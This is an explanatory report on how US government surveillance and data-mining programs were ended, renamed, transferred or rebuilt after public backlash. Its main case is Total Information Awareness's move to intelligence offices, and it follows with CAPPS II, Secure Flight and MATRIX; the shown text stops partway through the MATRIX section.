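# What Happens to Government Technology Programs After Political Backlash

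## What can happen to a program after a backlash, and how can its parts be traced?

Governments sometimes drop, rename or rearrange a security or surveillance program after a backlash, meaning organized opposition strong enough to threaten the program, whether from the public, a political party or the people who do the work. Two American cases from 2002 had very different outcomes. Operation TIPS was a plan to have truckers, letter carriers, train conductors and utility employees report suspicious activity (PrivacySOS, *FBI Profiling*). A law of November 25, 2002, bans all federal activity to implement it (*Prohibition of the Terrorism Information and Prevention System*, US Code, 2019 edition). The Defense Department set up the Office of Strategic Influence in November 2001 to win support abroad for the war on terrorism, according to *Strategic Influence Office 'Closed Down,' Says Rumsfeld*,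 a story carried by the military news service DVIDS. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld announced the office's closing at a February 2002 news briefing (*Defense Department News Briefing*, 2002), after critical press coverage. Nine months later, he told reporters, "You can have the name," referring to the critics, and added that the office's intended work was going on in other ways (Department of Defense, *Secretary Rumsfeld Media Availability En Route to Chile*, 2002).

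Both accounts leave questions open. Rumsfeld did not name a task, a funding amount or a successor office, so the claim that the work continued rests on his word. Congress banned Operation TIPS, but by 2010 the Department of Homeland Security was promoting the slogan "If You See Something, Say Something," alongside an effort to train state and local police to report suspicious behavior. Reason's *TIPS II* (2011) called this suspiciously similar to the banned program.

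### Five fates

Termination, in the strict sense, means that a program's money, staff and purpose all end and no successor does the same job. Renaming changes the program's title but leaves most of its money, staff and tasks in place. A transfer moves parts of the program to another office or agency. In a replacement, a new program does the same job using a different technique, supplier or legal power. A revival brings back an abandoned idea years later. The Homeland Security campaign is a possible example, though training police officers differs considerably from enlisting letter carriers.

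Scholars of public administration disagree about what counts as termination. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017) reviewed twelve studies in *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* and found two definitions. Researchers interested in political control tend to count almost any structural change, even a change of name, as an ending and a new start, because politicians made it. Researchers interested in the institution itself count only disbandment. When the Dutch government renamed its air traffic agency in 1998, the agency carried on, yet under the first definition the change can count as a termination. Measured survival rates therefore depend on which definition a study uses. Kuipers and colleagues propose studying "transitions" instead of the life and death of organizations. *Termination, aggregation, or replacement?* (Yesilkagit, 2021) starts from the same observation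 that a reorganization can change an agency's structure in several ways.

Different things can happen to different parts of a program, because officials can separate its name, office, money, contracts, staff, software, data, legal power and purpose. Congress can take away the money in a single vote, but a contractor may still have the code, another agency may still have copies of the data, and a new sponsor can hire the people who built the system. The agency may also keep the legal power under which it ran the program, and so could start it again.

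The parts of a program can fare very differently after a backlash. Congress cut off Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research program that aimed to detect terrorists by data mining. An intelligence research office then took up much of the work, while a project on privacy protection lost its funding, according to Harsha's *Total Information Awareness* (2006). Some lawmakers had anticipated a transfer. A House provision of July 2003, which beSpacific reproduced in *Limitations on Total Information Awareness Program Deployment*, would have restricted transferring the program or any of its components to another agency.

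### How American programs get their money and lose it

A program's exposure to a backlash depends partly on which agency runs it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays outside researchers to try out speculative military technology and leaves others to use the results. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts and analyzes foreign communications, and most of its spending is secret. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops measurements and technical standards, mostly in public.

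All three depend on Congress for money, and Congress normally acts in two steps, which Saturno (2023) describes in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*. First, an authorizing law creates or continues an agency or program and sets its duties and limits, but provides no money. Then an appropriation, usually passed each year, lets the agency commit funds and make payments. A program can therefore exist in law with nothing to spend. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Funding Mechanisms in the Federal Budget Process, and Selected Examples*, the yearly process determines how far a program gets funded, "if at all."

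Congress also sometimes funds programs whose authorization has expired. It can do so because House and Senate rules, not the Constitution, require a program to be authorized before it is funded. The appropriation then provides the legal authority for the program. An expired authorization is therefore poor evidence that a program has stopped. Congress can stop a program by repealing its legal basis, leaving out its funding, or forbidding the agency to spend any money on it.

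Legislators who want to end a single research program have to name it in the law and define it broadly enough to cover the same work under another title. Congress funds DARPA through large accounts that each cover many projects, and the Defense Department's authorization and appropriation acts for fiscal 2003 did not identify the Total Information Awareness system, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Total Information Awareness Programs* (2003). Committee reports may give more detail, which agencies treat as binding. A program can thus start and grow without any vote on it by name. After the controversy over Total Information Awareness began, Congress used a separate fiscal 2003 spending law to require a detailed report on the program and threaten to cut off its funding.

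Presidents can act faster by issuing an executive order than by waiting for legislation, and the order has the force of law where the president has the constitutional or statutory authority to issue it, as the Congressional Research Service explains. But a later president can generally revoke or change the order, according to the service's introduction *Executive Orders*, and Congress can cancel its legal effect when it rests on power that Congress delegated. An order also provides no funding. Under House practice, an executive order alone does not count as authorization for an appropriation.

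Some of the law on spending is secret. An annual defense or intelligence law can have a classified annex, a document listing programs and sums the public cannot see. The annex for fiscal 2026 contains a schedule that "has the status of law," according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*. The practice dates from the 1970s, when congressional investigations of intelligence abuses led lawmakers to seek detailed control over secret programs without disclosing them. *Classified Legislation* (Rudesill, 2016) reviews 36 years of public laws and counts 124 provisions that give such documents legal force. As of 2016, nobody had published any of the documents, even with passages blacked out. Members of Congress may read them in a secure room, but few do.

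According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the Pentagon requested $89.9 billion for fiscal 2025 under budget lines for "classified programs," or 10.6 percent of its discretionary request. Part of that was "pass-through" money, which one body requests and another uses. The Department of the Air Force alone requested $45.1 billion of it, so researchers can't assume that the agency named on a budget line is the one using the money.

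### Following the parts

Even in the public budget, a program's cost depends on which parts are counted. In late 2002 a Pentagon official put Total Information Awareness at $10 million for the fiscal year, while a privacy group calculated $112 million. The Congressional Research Service reconciled the figures using DARPA's budget sheets, which identify each line by program-element number and project code. Ten million dollars paid for combining various tools into one prototype. The tools linked to that prototype brought the total to $110.6 million, and everything the responsible office managed came to $137.5 million. A report that a program "lost its money" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these sums it refers to.

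Contract numbers are better evidence than spending totals. If the government keeps paying the same company under the same contract after a program's announced end, the money and the supplier have continued. But the contract's scope may have changed, and public databases omit classified contracts.

Repeated wording can link a renamed project to its predecessor. *TIA Lives On*, a 2006 National Journal article by the reporter Shane Harris, used this method and argued that parts of Total Information Awareness had survived under code names. Harris found a public Defense Department document that described one code-named project using the phrase "prototype system for early warning and decision-making." The same phrase had appeared in the earlier program's contract papers, and two offices are unlikely to arrive at it independently. A match on a common phrase such as "tools for analysts" would not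 be evidence of a link. Even a close match shows only that someone reused a description, not that the software is the same.

Leaks supply what public documents leave out, and for classified programs they may be the only source. But the leaker chooses what to hand over, and readers seldom see the originals. Harris had internal e-mails and intelligence sources who would not speak on the record. The account is persuasive because public records agree with it at several points. In *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside the National Security Agency*, Harris told Democracy Now! that before the documents arrived, people who followed the subject knew generally that components had survived, but nobody would say where they had gone.

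Staff moves are weaker evidence. A manager who takes a new job brings knowledge and contacts, but may have moved only because they needed work. Moves are stronger evidence when several people go to the same sponsor at about the same time, especially if a contract goes with them.

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, can read files and question staff, so their reports are strong evidence on whatever they examined. But they may have examined only one office, and their findings hold for the date of the audit. Agencies may answer freedom-of-information requests with authentic internal papers, often late and with passages removed. They may also refuse to confirm or deny that any papers exist. An NSA spokesman used the same wording when National Journal asked about the transferred projects. Such a reply is not evidence either way, since an agency can give it about a program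 that never existed. Lawsuits have not always helped, and by 2007 every legal attempt to force the release of total intelligence spending had failed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Spending*.

Announcements that a program is over are the weakest evidence of what happened to it, even when the speaker means them. In September 2003, Senator Ron Wyden, a leading opponent of Total Information Awareness, declared, "The lights are out" (Government Executive, *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness*, 2003). In February 2006, he asked intelligence chiefs whether the program's projects were continuing elsewhere. Two said they did not know, and a third offered to answer in closed session. Rumsfeld's remark about the Office of Strategic Influence is somewhat better evidence, because officials have more reason to say that condemned work stopped than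 to volunteer that it continued. But he was also taunting his critics and may have exaggerated.

### Five tests of opacity

Opacity is how little outsiders can learn about a program's existence, budget, results and reasons for decisions. Five yes-or-no questions make it possible to compare one body with another, or the same body before and after a backlash:

1. Is the body's existence public?
2. Is its budget public?
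3. Are its results published?
4. Does it answer legislators and information requests?
5. Can outsiders check its work?

The more "no" answers a body gets, the more opaque it is. The US government has published its total intelligence spending since 2007 but keeps the breakdown classified, as Access Now has complained. An agency whose budget appears only as part of that total therefore fails the budget test. An answer given to legislators only in closed sessions also counts as a "no," because the public learns nothing from it. The third and fifth questions can have different answers, because a body may publish its conclusions but withhold the data and methods needed to test them.

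The Total Information Awareness research failed nearly all five. Harsha, who spoke for an association of computing researchers, said that once the research became classified, researchers could not tell how much of it survived, and they could not question its approach or any remaining privacy protections.

### The cases nobody hears about

People can write a program's history only if it has attracted attention, and some programs attract less than others. While Congress was ending Total Information Awareness (TIA), an intelligence research office was funding a comparable effort called Novel Intelligence from Massive Data (NIMD). NIMD's existence was public, and a website carried a summary of it. But it had a low public profile and no notorious director, and it continued undisturbed, as Secrecy News reported in *TIA Terminated, but NIMD Lives On* (2003).

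When a program, or part of one, survives in secret, the public can learn of it only if someone reveals it, and even then the news media may not report it. Rumsfeld's remark was in a transcript on the Pentagon's website, but a search of a large news database found no major American outlet that had reported it, according to *Is Office of Strategic Influence Gone?*, an advisory posted by Global Issues.

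Quiet endings are also missed, because a project canceled without a scandal gives reporters little to write about. In the late 1990s the NSA developed a pilot program for sifting communications data within the limits of privacy law, then shelved it after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The public learned of it in May 2006 from a Baltimore Sun story, which Talking Points Memo's *Editors' Blog* (2006) quotes. The officials who served as the story's sources blamed the decision on bureaucratic infighting and the White House's expansion of the agency's powers.

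Collections of famous cases leave out some programs that survived a backlash, which makes programs look easier to end than they are. They also leave out some that ended, which has the opposite effect. Nobody knows how many of either are missing, so these collections can show how a program may survive or end, but not how often programs survive.

Calculating a rate would also require a full list of programs, and none exists. In *Expiration of Authorizations of Programs* (2022), the Office of the Clerk of the House reported "significant challenges" to compiling even a complete list of federal programs and their expiry dates. For data mining, the closest thing to a census is *Data Mining* (2004), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress. GAO surveyed 128 departments and agencies, and 52 of them reported 199 planned or running efforts. If GAO staff found an unreported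 effort in the technical literature, they added it only if the agency's chief information officer agreed. Seven agencies never replied. The Washington Times (2004) noted that the survey left out classified programs and that the CIA and the NSA were among the agencies that did not respond.

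## Where did Total Information Awareness go after Congress cut its money?

Congress shut down Total Information Awareness (TIA) in September 2003, but the same law let some of the sponsoring office's research continue openly at DARPA. That research made up about half of the office's budget request for fiscal 2003, or about 30 percent of its request for fiscal 2004. Another part moved into the secret intelligence budget under new names. The research on protecting privacy is the clearest example of work that ended.

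### What DARPA was trying to build

The plan came from John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser to President Ronald Reagan, and his friend Brian Sharkey, who had managed a related Defense Department project. They took it to the Pentagon shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001, according to National Journal (2006). DARPA opened an Information Awareness Office in January 2002 and hired Poindexter to run it. The office took over several existing projects and started others. In the narrow sense, TIA was the prototype that would tie these projects together.

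In an August 2002 speech, quoted at length in the National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), Poindexter argued that terrorists preparing an attack have to make transactions, which leave traces in records. Analysts playing terrorists would imagine an attack and work out what its planners would have to buy, rent or book. Software would then look for that combination across visa applications, arrest records, car rentals, airline tickets and other files, and investigators would follow up on the people it picked out. Because the search began with a pattern instead of a suspect, it needed access to the records of many people who had no connection to terrorism.

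DARPA told Congress that it was testing the tools only on invented data and on intelligence the government already held lawfully. The main test site was an Army intelligence center at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, and some of the data there concerned Americans, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) lists the NSA and the CIA among the agencies that had joined the tests or planned to. Intelligence agencies were therefore familiar with the tools before Congress cut the program's money.

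Nobody had shown that the method would work. The Congressional Research Service illustrated the problem with a database of one million people, 5,000 of them terrorists. If the software flags 30 percent of the terrorists and 30 percent of everyone else, it catches 1,500 terrorists and 298,500 innocent people, so investigators must check 200 people for every terrorist they find. The service called these assumptions optimistic, but software with equal rates does no better than picking names at random. A far better tool that flags 90 percent of terrorists and 1 percent of others would catch 4,500 terrorists and 9,950 innocent people. With only 50 terrorists in the million, closer to what experts thought plausible, the same tool would catch 45 and flag about 10,000 others. DARPA replied that it would tag someone as a suspect only after several different checks.

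The office requested $137.5 million for fiscal 2003, but other totals also circulated. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, arrived at nearly the same total, about $140 million (EFF (2003)). Press reports of "over $200 million" covered three years. The Congressional Research Service's total for the same three years was $317 million, including money for projects that predated the office. DARPA gave Congress a much smaller figure, $53.8 million for fiscal 2003 through 2005. EFF called that figure misleading because it covered only the prototype and left out the projects that would feed it. For fiscal 2004, the Pentagon sought $169.2 million for the full set of projects.

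### How the opposition grew

The program's name alarmed people, and so did its director, John Poindexter. A jury had convicted him of misleading Congress about the Iran-Contra affair, in which the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran and diverted the proceeds to Nicaraguan rebels, though an appeals court later overturned the conviction. In November 2002 the New York Times columnist William Safire warned that the government would soon have a file on each reader's purchases, prescriptions, e-mails and travel. City Journal's *What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, which criticizes the backlash, describes a rush of hostile editorials within hours. Safire wrote as if the government could have these files within weeks, but DARPA expected the prototype to take three to five years.

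Congress first tried to supervise TIA through an amendment by Senator Ron Wyden. In February 2003, it demanded a report within 90 days on the program's spending, likely effectiveness and effect on privacy. Without the report, the research would lose its funding unless the president certified that the report was impracticable and that ending the research would endanger national security. The amendment also required Congress's specific approval before any TIA component could be deployed or transferred to another agency. But it exempted components for military operations abroad and for foreign intelligence work against people who were not "U.S. persons," a category that includes permanent residents as well as citizens. A similar exemption later affected which parts of TIA survived.

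On May 20, 2003, the administration delivered DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program*, which announced the program's change of name from Total Information Awareness. The report said the old name had given some people the impression that the system would build dossiers on citizens. The Inspector General said DARPA changed the name to ease public concern. The office, projects and budget plan stayed the same, and the new name did not ease that concern. That summer DARPA also dropped FutureMAP, the research behind the Policy Analysis Market, a planned market for bets on political events. Poindexter resigned in August.

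DARPA had also left itself open to criticism. The Inspector General found no privacy violations, but criticized the agency for skipping a privacy impact assessment, a written account of how a system will protect personal information. The law did not require one for this research, but DARPA expected police agencies to use the technology eventually, and its three main contracts for the prototype's architecture included no work on privacy. ASIS International's *Digging Deeper into Data Mining* (2004) reported that a Pentagon advisory committee called TIA "a flawed effort to achieve worthwhile ends" and said DARPA had "stumbled badly."

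### What section 8131 banned and what it allowed

Section 8131 of the defense appropriations act for fiscal 2004 ended the program. The Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003) contains the section's text and the negotiators' explanation.

The first subsection forbids the government to commit money from that law "or any other Act" to TIA, so an agency could not evade the ban by using a different account. The third subsection defines TIA just as broadly, covering the program under either name, "any successor program" at any federal department, and the individual components that DARPA developed. Read alone, these two passages seem to rule out renaming the program or transferring it.

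But the first subsection also exempts a program "hereby authorized" for "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence." The classified annex describes that program, and its money comes from the National Foreign Intelligence Program, the combined budget of the intelligence agencies. Congress itself allowed some of the work to continue in secret, so the agencies did not need a loophole. Whether a project was a forbidden successor or a permitted tool could depend on the annex, which the public cannot read.

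The second subsection lets agencies deploy the permitted tools only in lawful military operations outside the United States, or in foreign intelligence activities conducted "wholly overseas" or "wholly against non-United States citizens." This restriction does not apply to research and development. The wording also protects fewer people than the Wyden amendment did, because permanent residents of the United States are non-citizens.

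In their statement, the negotiators told DARPA to close the Information Awareness Office immediately and listed the only projects the agency could keep: a system for spotting disease outbreaks, two war-gaming projects, and a group of five projects on translating and processing speech and text. They said none of these was a component of TIA, but DARPA's own budget papers had linked several of them to the TIA prototype, and the Inspector General noted that three of the four items on the list had originally been part of the program. IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA* counted the same items as eight projects and put DARPA's total 2004 request for them at $51.2 million, about 30 percent of the request for the whole office.

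### Where the parts went

The first detailed report of a transfer came five months later, in the Associated Press story *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies* (Sniffen, 2004). Congressional, federal and research officials said that some projects had moved to intelligence offices, but the congressional officials would not identify them. People with direct knowledge of the contracts said the surviving projects included some of the 18 in Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery, which developed software to find connections among people, places and events. One researcher in that group had tested tools on an archive of physics papers and a movie database, which shows how easily such software can be applied to different kinds of data.

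National Journal reported in 2006 that Total Information Awareness work had moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA). George Tenet, then director of the CIA, had founded this office in 1998 to pay for research useful to all the intelligence agencies. It worked inside NSA headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland, and had only eight technologists of its own. It was already running Novel Intelligence from Massive Data, the comparable program that Congress left alone. Sniffen found that in September 2002 ARDA had awarded more than a dozen companies and university researchers $64 million in contracts for this program. At least six of them had also worked for Poindexter.

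The TIA prototype moved to ARDA under the name "Basketball." DARPA had awarded a $19 million contract for it in late 2002 to Hicks & Associates, a consulting firm where Sharkey was an executive. When Congress cut the money, Sharkey told subcontractors by e-mail that "a new sponsor has come forward" and that much of the earlier work could continue. Another employee reminded staff that TIA "has been terminated and should be referenced in that fashion." A public Defense Department document showed that Basketball was fully funded until at least September 2004 and was being tested at a center that ARDA ran jointly with SAIC, the contractor that owned Hicks. Nobody has published what ARDA paid.

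Genoa II, a project to develop software that would help analysts and officials work together to anticipate attacks, became "Topsail." SAIC received a $3.7 million Topsail award in October 2005, and the government's announcement repeated Genoa II's description almost word for word. By February 2006, Topsail was "in the process of being canceled due to lack of funds," according to a spokesman for the Air Force laboratory that administered the contracts. The transfer seems to have extended the project by little more than two years.

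In 2006 the new Director of National Intelligence took control of ARDA from the NSA and renamed it the Disruptive Technology Office. The following year it became part of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds speculative research for all the intelligence agencies. The sponsor survived these changes, but that does not show that any TIA project lasted as long.

The table sets the Congressional Research Service's budget figures beside the negotiators' list and the reports by National Journal and Sniffen.

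| Research at Poindexter's office | Fiscal 2003 request | Known or reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| TIA prototype | $10.0 million | Moved to ARDA as Basketball |
| Genoa and Genoa II | $7.0 million | Genoa II moved to ARDA as Topsail |
| Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery | $14.0 million | Some projects moved to intelligence offices |
| Translation and speech | $35.5 million | On the list DARPA could keep |
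| War-gaming (two projects) | $22.5 million | On the list DARPA could keep |
| Disease surveillance | $13.5 million | On the list, but lost its privacy research |
| Genisys (searching many databases at once) | $11.0 million | Not on the list; lost its privacy research |
| Identifying people at a distance | $14.5 million | Not on the list |
| Network security and misinformation | $9.5 million | Not on the list |

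By this count, projects worth $71.5 million, or 52 percent of the 2003 request, could continue in public view. Their share of the 2004 request was only about 30 percent, because DARPA planned to spend less on them and more on the rest. At most $31 million, or 23 percent of the 2003 request, was for projects that reporters traced wholly or partly to intelligence offices. The other $35 million was for work with no reported destination, which may have ended or moved in secret. In Democracy Now!'s public account of its 2006 interview, Harris said that Basketball and Topsail together were "the bulk of what TIA was." That may be a fair description of the design, because the prototype was the core that connected everything else, but the two projects made up about 12 percent of the office's request.

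### What happened to the privacy research

Two research teams were building privacy protections for Poindexter's office. At the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California, Teresa Lunt's team was developing a "privacy appliance," a device that would stand between a government analyst and a private database. The analyst would send a question, and the device would return an answer without names. It would block combinations of questions that could reveal an ordinary person's identity, release identifying details only to authorized users, and keep a permanent log that nobody could alter. An independent body would operate the device so that the government would not control it.

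The project lost its money along with the rest of Genisys. Lunt offered to adapt the software for ARDA's similar program, but told the Associated Press that ARDA turned the offer down because "they don't want to get into any area Congress doesn't want to fund" (CBS News, *Privacy Safeguards Quietly Killed*, 2004). ARDA would not say whether it was sponsoring its own privacy research.

Latanya Sweeney of Carnegie Mellon University had developed the other tool, which hid patients' names in the disease surveillance system. Congress let DARPA keep that system, so Section 8131 cannot fully explain why Sweeney's tool lost its funding. Sweeney said officials from several agencies had suggested they might continue the work but "came through with zero dollars."

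It is harder to judge how much protection was lost, because the appliance was a research project and not a finished safeguard. The National Research Council found serious gaps in the design. One proposed technique would report only totals or averages for groups of a given size, but its proponents had given few details about how analysts could work with such data. Protecting several databases separately does not guarantee privacy once someone merges them. No technique could protect a person's privacy after an authorized user had received exact, linked records about them. Further research might have solved some of these problems, or shown that they had no good solution.

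### Did the cut make matters worse?

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded in a 2008 study that the immediate results were largely counterproductive. According to the study, Congress had driven the Pentagon's data mining out of public view, freed it from earlier legal restrictions, blocked money for privacy technology and weakened the policy debate. The study quoted K. A. Taipale, a scholar of law and technology, who had called the cut a likely "pyrrhic victory" for civil liberties. Taipale argued that open research would have let Congress and the public settle the rules while engineers built protections to match, and that without it, similar projects would continue in agencies that outsiders could not easily examine. David Sobel of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a leading opponent of TIA, also told IEEE Spectrum that closing the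 office "drives them underground," but still considered it a good first step.

The evidence that privacy research lost its funding is strong, because the researchers who lost the money described it themselves. The claim about legal restrictions is weaker. The Wyden amendment allowed agencies to use TIA tools on Americans with specific approval from Congress, while section 8131 barred them from using the transferred tools against citizens in the United States at all. According to Secrecy News, Senator Daniel Inouye, who helped negotiate the law, said the surviving programs would have all the civil liberties safeguards of other foreign intelligence work.

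Congress also stopped a plan larger than the projects that survived. Pentagon officials had planned to give a finished system to civilian law enforcement agencies, and the law prevented that. The Congressional Research Service estimated that DARPA would have spent about $600 million more over four years if past funding trends had held. The cut also hurt contractors. Doug Lenat, whose company Cycorp had worked on the program, reported an "enormous seven-figure deficit," which suggests that not every project simply changed sponsors.

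However, the public had no way to check whether agencies obeyed the limit on domestic use. In March 2004, Wyden's spokesman complained that Congress was not learning enough about who was doing the research or where it was heading. The limit was also temporary and covered only tools paid for under one budget heading. It did not apply to the NSA's separate warrantless eavesdropping program, which President George W. Bush had authorized on other grounds.

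So the reply to the National Research Council is convincing on the program's scale and on what the law permitted, but it offers little assurance about what agencies did. Taipale's alternative is also uncertain. An open TIA might have produced good privacy tools, but DARPA had left them out of its main contracts for the prototype and seriously considered policy only after the outcry began.

### How much of this rests on one reporter?

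Much of the later writing on TIA's survival relies on Shane Harris's reporting. The National Research Council's account of the transfer cites Harris's article and follows its wording closely, and Democracy Now! interviewed Harris about it. These accounts therefore count as one source.

Some of the story has independent support. Section 8131 shows that Congress provided for a secret program, and Sniffen reported transfers two years before Harris, relying on other officials and researchers. A December 2003 audit by the Department of Defense Inspector General lists a TIA contract for a "Closed-Loop, End-To-End Prototype System For Early Warning and Decision Making." This confirms the TIA half of the match in wording that Harris later found between TIA and Basketball. The internal e-mails and the identification of ARDA as the new sponsor still depend on Harris's documents and unnamed sources.

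In March 2004 the Defense Department said that it had not shared TIA's data-mining technology, according to The Washington Times (2004). This denial is hard to reconcile with Sniffen's report, but the two may not conflict completely. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so a move to an office at NSA headquarters might not count as sharing. ARDA could also have hired the contractors without receiving anything from DARPA. Government Executive's earlier article *Data-mining advisory group at Defense may continue work* (2003) reports that the chairman of the Pentagon's advisory committee mentioned another possible destination for some functions, the Army's intelligence command.

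People often cite a New York Times article of August 2012 as further proof that TIA survived at the NSA. MPR News' *The rise of the surveillance state* (2012) identifies it as an opinion piece by Harris, so it is not an independent source. The full text, which the human rights group Equipo Nizkor reposted as *Giving In to the Surveillance State* (2012), also complicates the claim that the NSA's program descended from TIA. Harris wrote that the NSA was already pursuing its own, much larger version when Poindexter described TIA to the agency's director in March 2002. After 2003, in Harris's account, the NSA took up many of Poindexter's ideas, which is a much looser connection than inheriting a contract or a piece of software. Harris wrote that the agency left out software to hide identities until a court ordered their release, and logs to show whether it was sweeping up innocent people's communications.

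In a later essay for the legal website Lawfare, Harris recalled becoming "enamored" of information technology's power to solve security problems and finding TIA especially intriguing. Harris is therefore less likely to have invented claims out of hostility to the program, but may also have been more inclined to believe that Poindexter's privacy tools would have worked.

The documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked in 2013 show that the NSA's programs resembled TIA, but not that they grew out of it. The agency collected telephone and internet records in bulk and analyzed the links among people, much as TIA's critics had feared. One of the documents, a draft report by the NSA's inspector general, dates the start of the agency's warrantless program to October 2001, three months before DARPA opened Poindexter's office. The NSA may still have borrowed TIA tools later. Poindexter's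 former deputy, Robert Popp, told National Journal that the agency had not used them for domestic eavesdropping as part of his research, but that he could not speak to what it did separately.

### The comparison with federal data merging since 2025

TIA has become a common comparison for the Trump administration's efforts to combine government records. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team President Donald Trump created in 2025 to cut costs, reportedly sought a single database of records from many agencies. Brookings' *Privacy under siege* (2025) treats TIA as a precedent but credits Poindexter's office with stating a specific purpose, detecting terrorist plots, and explaining how searching for patterns would serve it. DOGE offered general goals such as efficiency and less fraud. Brookings also doubts that the Privacy Act of 1974, which restricts how agencies share personal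 records, could prevent a central database if every agency published the required notices.

Cindy Cohn, EFF's executive director, called the plan a "throwback" to TIA, which public and congressional outcry had stopped, "at least publicly." EFF later pointed to a tool Palantir was developing for Immigration and Customs Enforcement. 404 Media reported that the tool puts possible deportation targets on a map, opens a file on each person and scores how likely an address is to be current. Some of the addresses come from the health department that runs Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes.

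Neither Brookings nor EFF traces these systems to TIA's contracts, software or staff, so the comparison is about what the government can learn by combining records. DARPA said it was testing a TIA prototype on invented data and existing intelligence, while immigration officers were already using Palantir's tool to find places where many people they might detain could live.

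## Which other data-mining systems were rebuilt, and which really ended?

Opposition similar to that against Total Information Awareness shut down four other American data systems between 2004 and 2007, but at least part of each system's work continued. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) rebuilt its passenger screening system in a narrower form. Police in several states kept a shared database's search software, the Department of Homeland Security replaced its own analysis tool with commercial products, and the Pentagon sent its threat reports to the FBI. Britain's National Identity Register, which held the personal details behind a national identity card, came closest to ending completely. Parliament abolished the register in 2010 and ordered the government to destroy the data, though a later government tried to bring back a state-issued identity in digital form.

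### CAPPS II became Secure Flight

In the late 1990s, American airlines began using the Computer-Assisted Passenger Prescreening System (CAPPS I) to decide which passengers needed a closer search. They compared each reservation with a set of rules and each name with government watch lists. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created TSA and required a computer system that would evaluate every passenger. TSA began developing CAPPS II in March 2003 and planned to run it itself, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2005). The new system would check identities against commercial databases, look for wanted criminals, and search travel and transaction histories for patterns that might reveal unknown terrorists. It would then rate each passenger as an acceptable, unknown or unacceptable risk.

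GAO's *Aviation Security* (2004) noted fears that under the plan TSA would single out the wrong travelers and compromise their privacy. Privacy concerns also made airlines slower to hand over passenger data for testing, which put the project behind schedule. GAO (2004) found that TSA had not fully addressed seven of the eight issues Congress had named for it to settle, including privacy, security and a way for passengers to correct mistakes. TSA also had no complete plan for what the system would do, when it would be ready or how much it would cost.

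The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent, canceled CAPPS II in August 2004 after congressional hearings and an internal review. (The summary page for GAO's *Aviation Security* gives August 2005, which must be an error because GAO had described the cancellation in March 2005.) A month before the decision, the 9/11 Commission had recommended that the government take over passenger screening from the airlines and use its own, larger watch list. This gave the department a strong reason to replace CAPPS II, and TSA announced Secure Flight shortly after the cancellation.

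Secure Flight kept much of CAPPS II. It would run on a software platform that TSA had begun building for the earlier program, including the part that matches names with watch lists. In November 2004 the department merged the office that had developed CAPPS II with another, and the combined office took charge of Secure Flight. TSA had $35 million for the work in fiscal 2005, and the president requested about $81 million for 2006.

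TSA had planned seven capabilities for CAPPS II. By March 2005 it had definitely kept one of them and removed three:

| Capability planned for CAPPS II | Plan for Secure Flight, March 2005 |
|---|---|
| Matching names with watch lists | Kept, with a larger list |
| Applying the CAPPS I rules | Undecided |
| Confirming identity with commercial data | Undecided, pending tests |
| Checking for wanted criminals | Removed |
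| Searching for patterns that suggest unknown terrorists | Removed |
| Using a list of travelers cleared in advance | Undecided |
| Using temporary alert lists, such as stolen passports | Removed |

TSA also replaced the risk ratings. Under the new plan, watch-list matches, random selection and possibly the old CAPPS I rules would determine whether a passenger got normal screening, got extra screening or was refused boarding. Secure Flight would cover only domestic flights, whereas TSA had designed CAPPS II for international flights as well.

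TSA gave up commercial data more slowly. In early 2005, GAO judged that TSA's method for measuring whether such data improved screening was inadequate, according to Nextgov's *Screening metrics need work, GAO says* (2005). By 2007, TSA had dropped commercial data such as credit card histories, Deseret News' *Data mining tool scrapped after concerns over privacy* reported.

In October 2004, Congress let TSA test Secure Flight but barred the agency from deploying it until GAO reported that the program had met ten conditions. TSA had to test the system under full load and show that it was accurate, check the quality of the databases, estimate lifetime costs, and make allowances for states with unusual air transportation needs. It also had to set up an internal oversight board, supervise the system's use, guard against abuse, prevent unauthorized access, resolve all privacy concerns, and give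 passengers a way to correct errors. By March 2005, TSA had met only the condition on the oversight board. In 2006, GAO reported that TSA still had not issued its privacy notices or settled how passengers could appeal. According to the contents of GAO's certification review, auditors were still reassessing the program's cost estimate and schedule in April 2009.

Outsiders could see far more of Secure Flight than of the projects that moved out of Total Information Awareness. GAO published the program's budget, schedule and progress on each condition, though it put some security information in a separate restricted letter. TSA officials told GAO that the first tests had gone well, but they had not fully documented the results, so GAO could not assess them independently.

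### MATRIX passed to the states and a data company

The Multistate Anti-Terrorism Information Exchange, or MATRIX, gave police quick access to billions of pieces of information on potential suspects. It combined state vehicle and crime records with commercial databases owned by Seisint, a private company, according to AP. The ACLU, which campaigned against MATRIX, says on its page *MATRIX* that the system also searched the files for "anomalies" that might indicate terrorism or other crime. The federal government spent about $12 million on the pilot, which began in 2002 and initially involved 13 states, according to Route Fifty's *Florida tries to revive anti-terror database* (2005).

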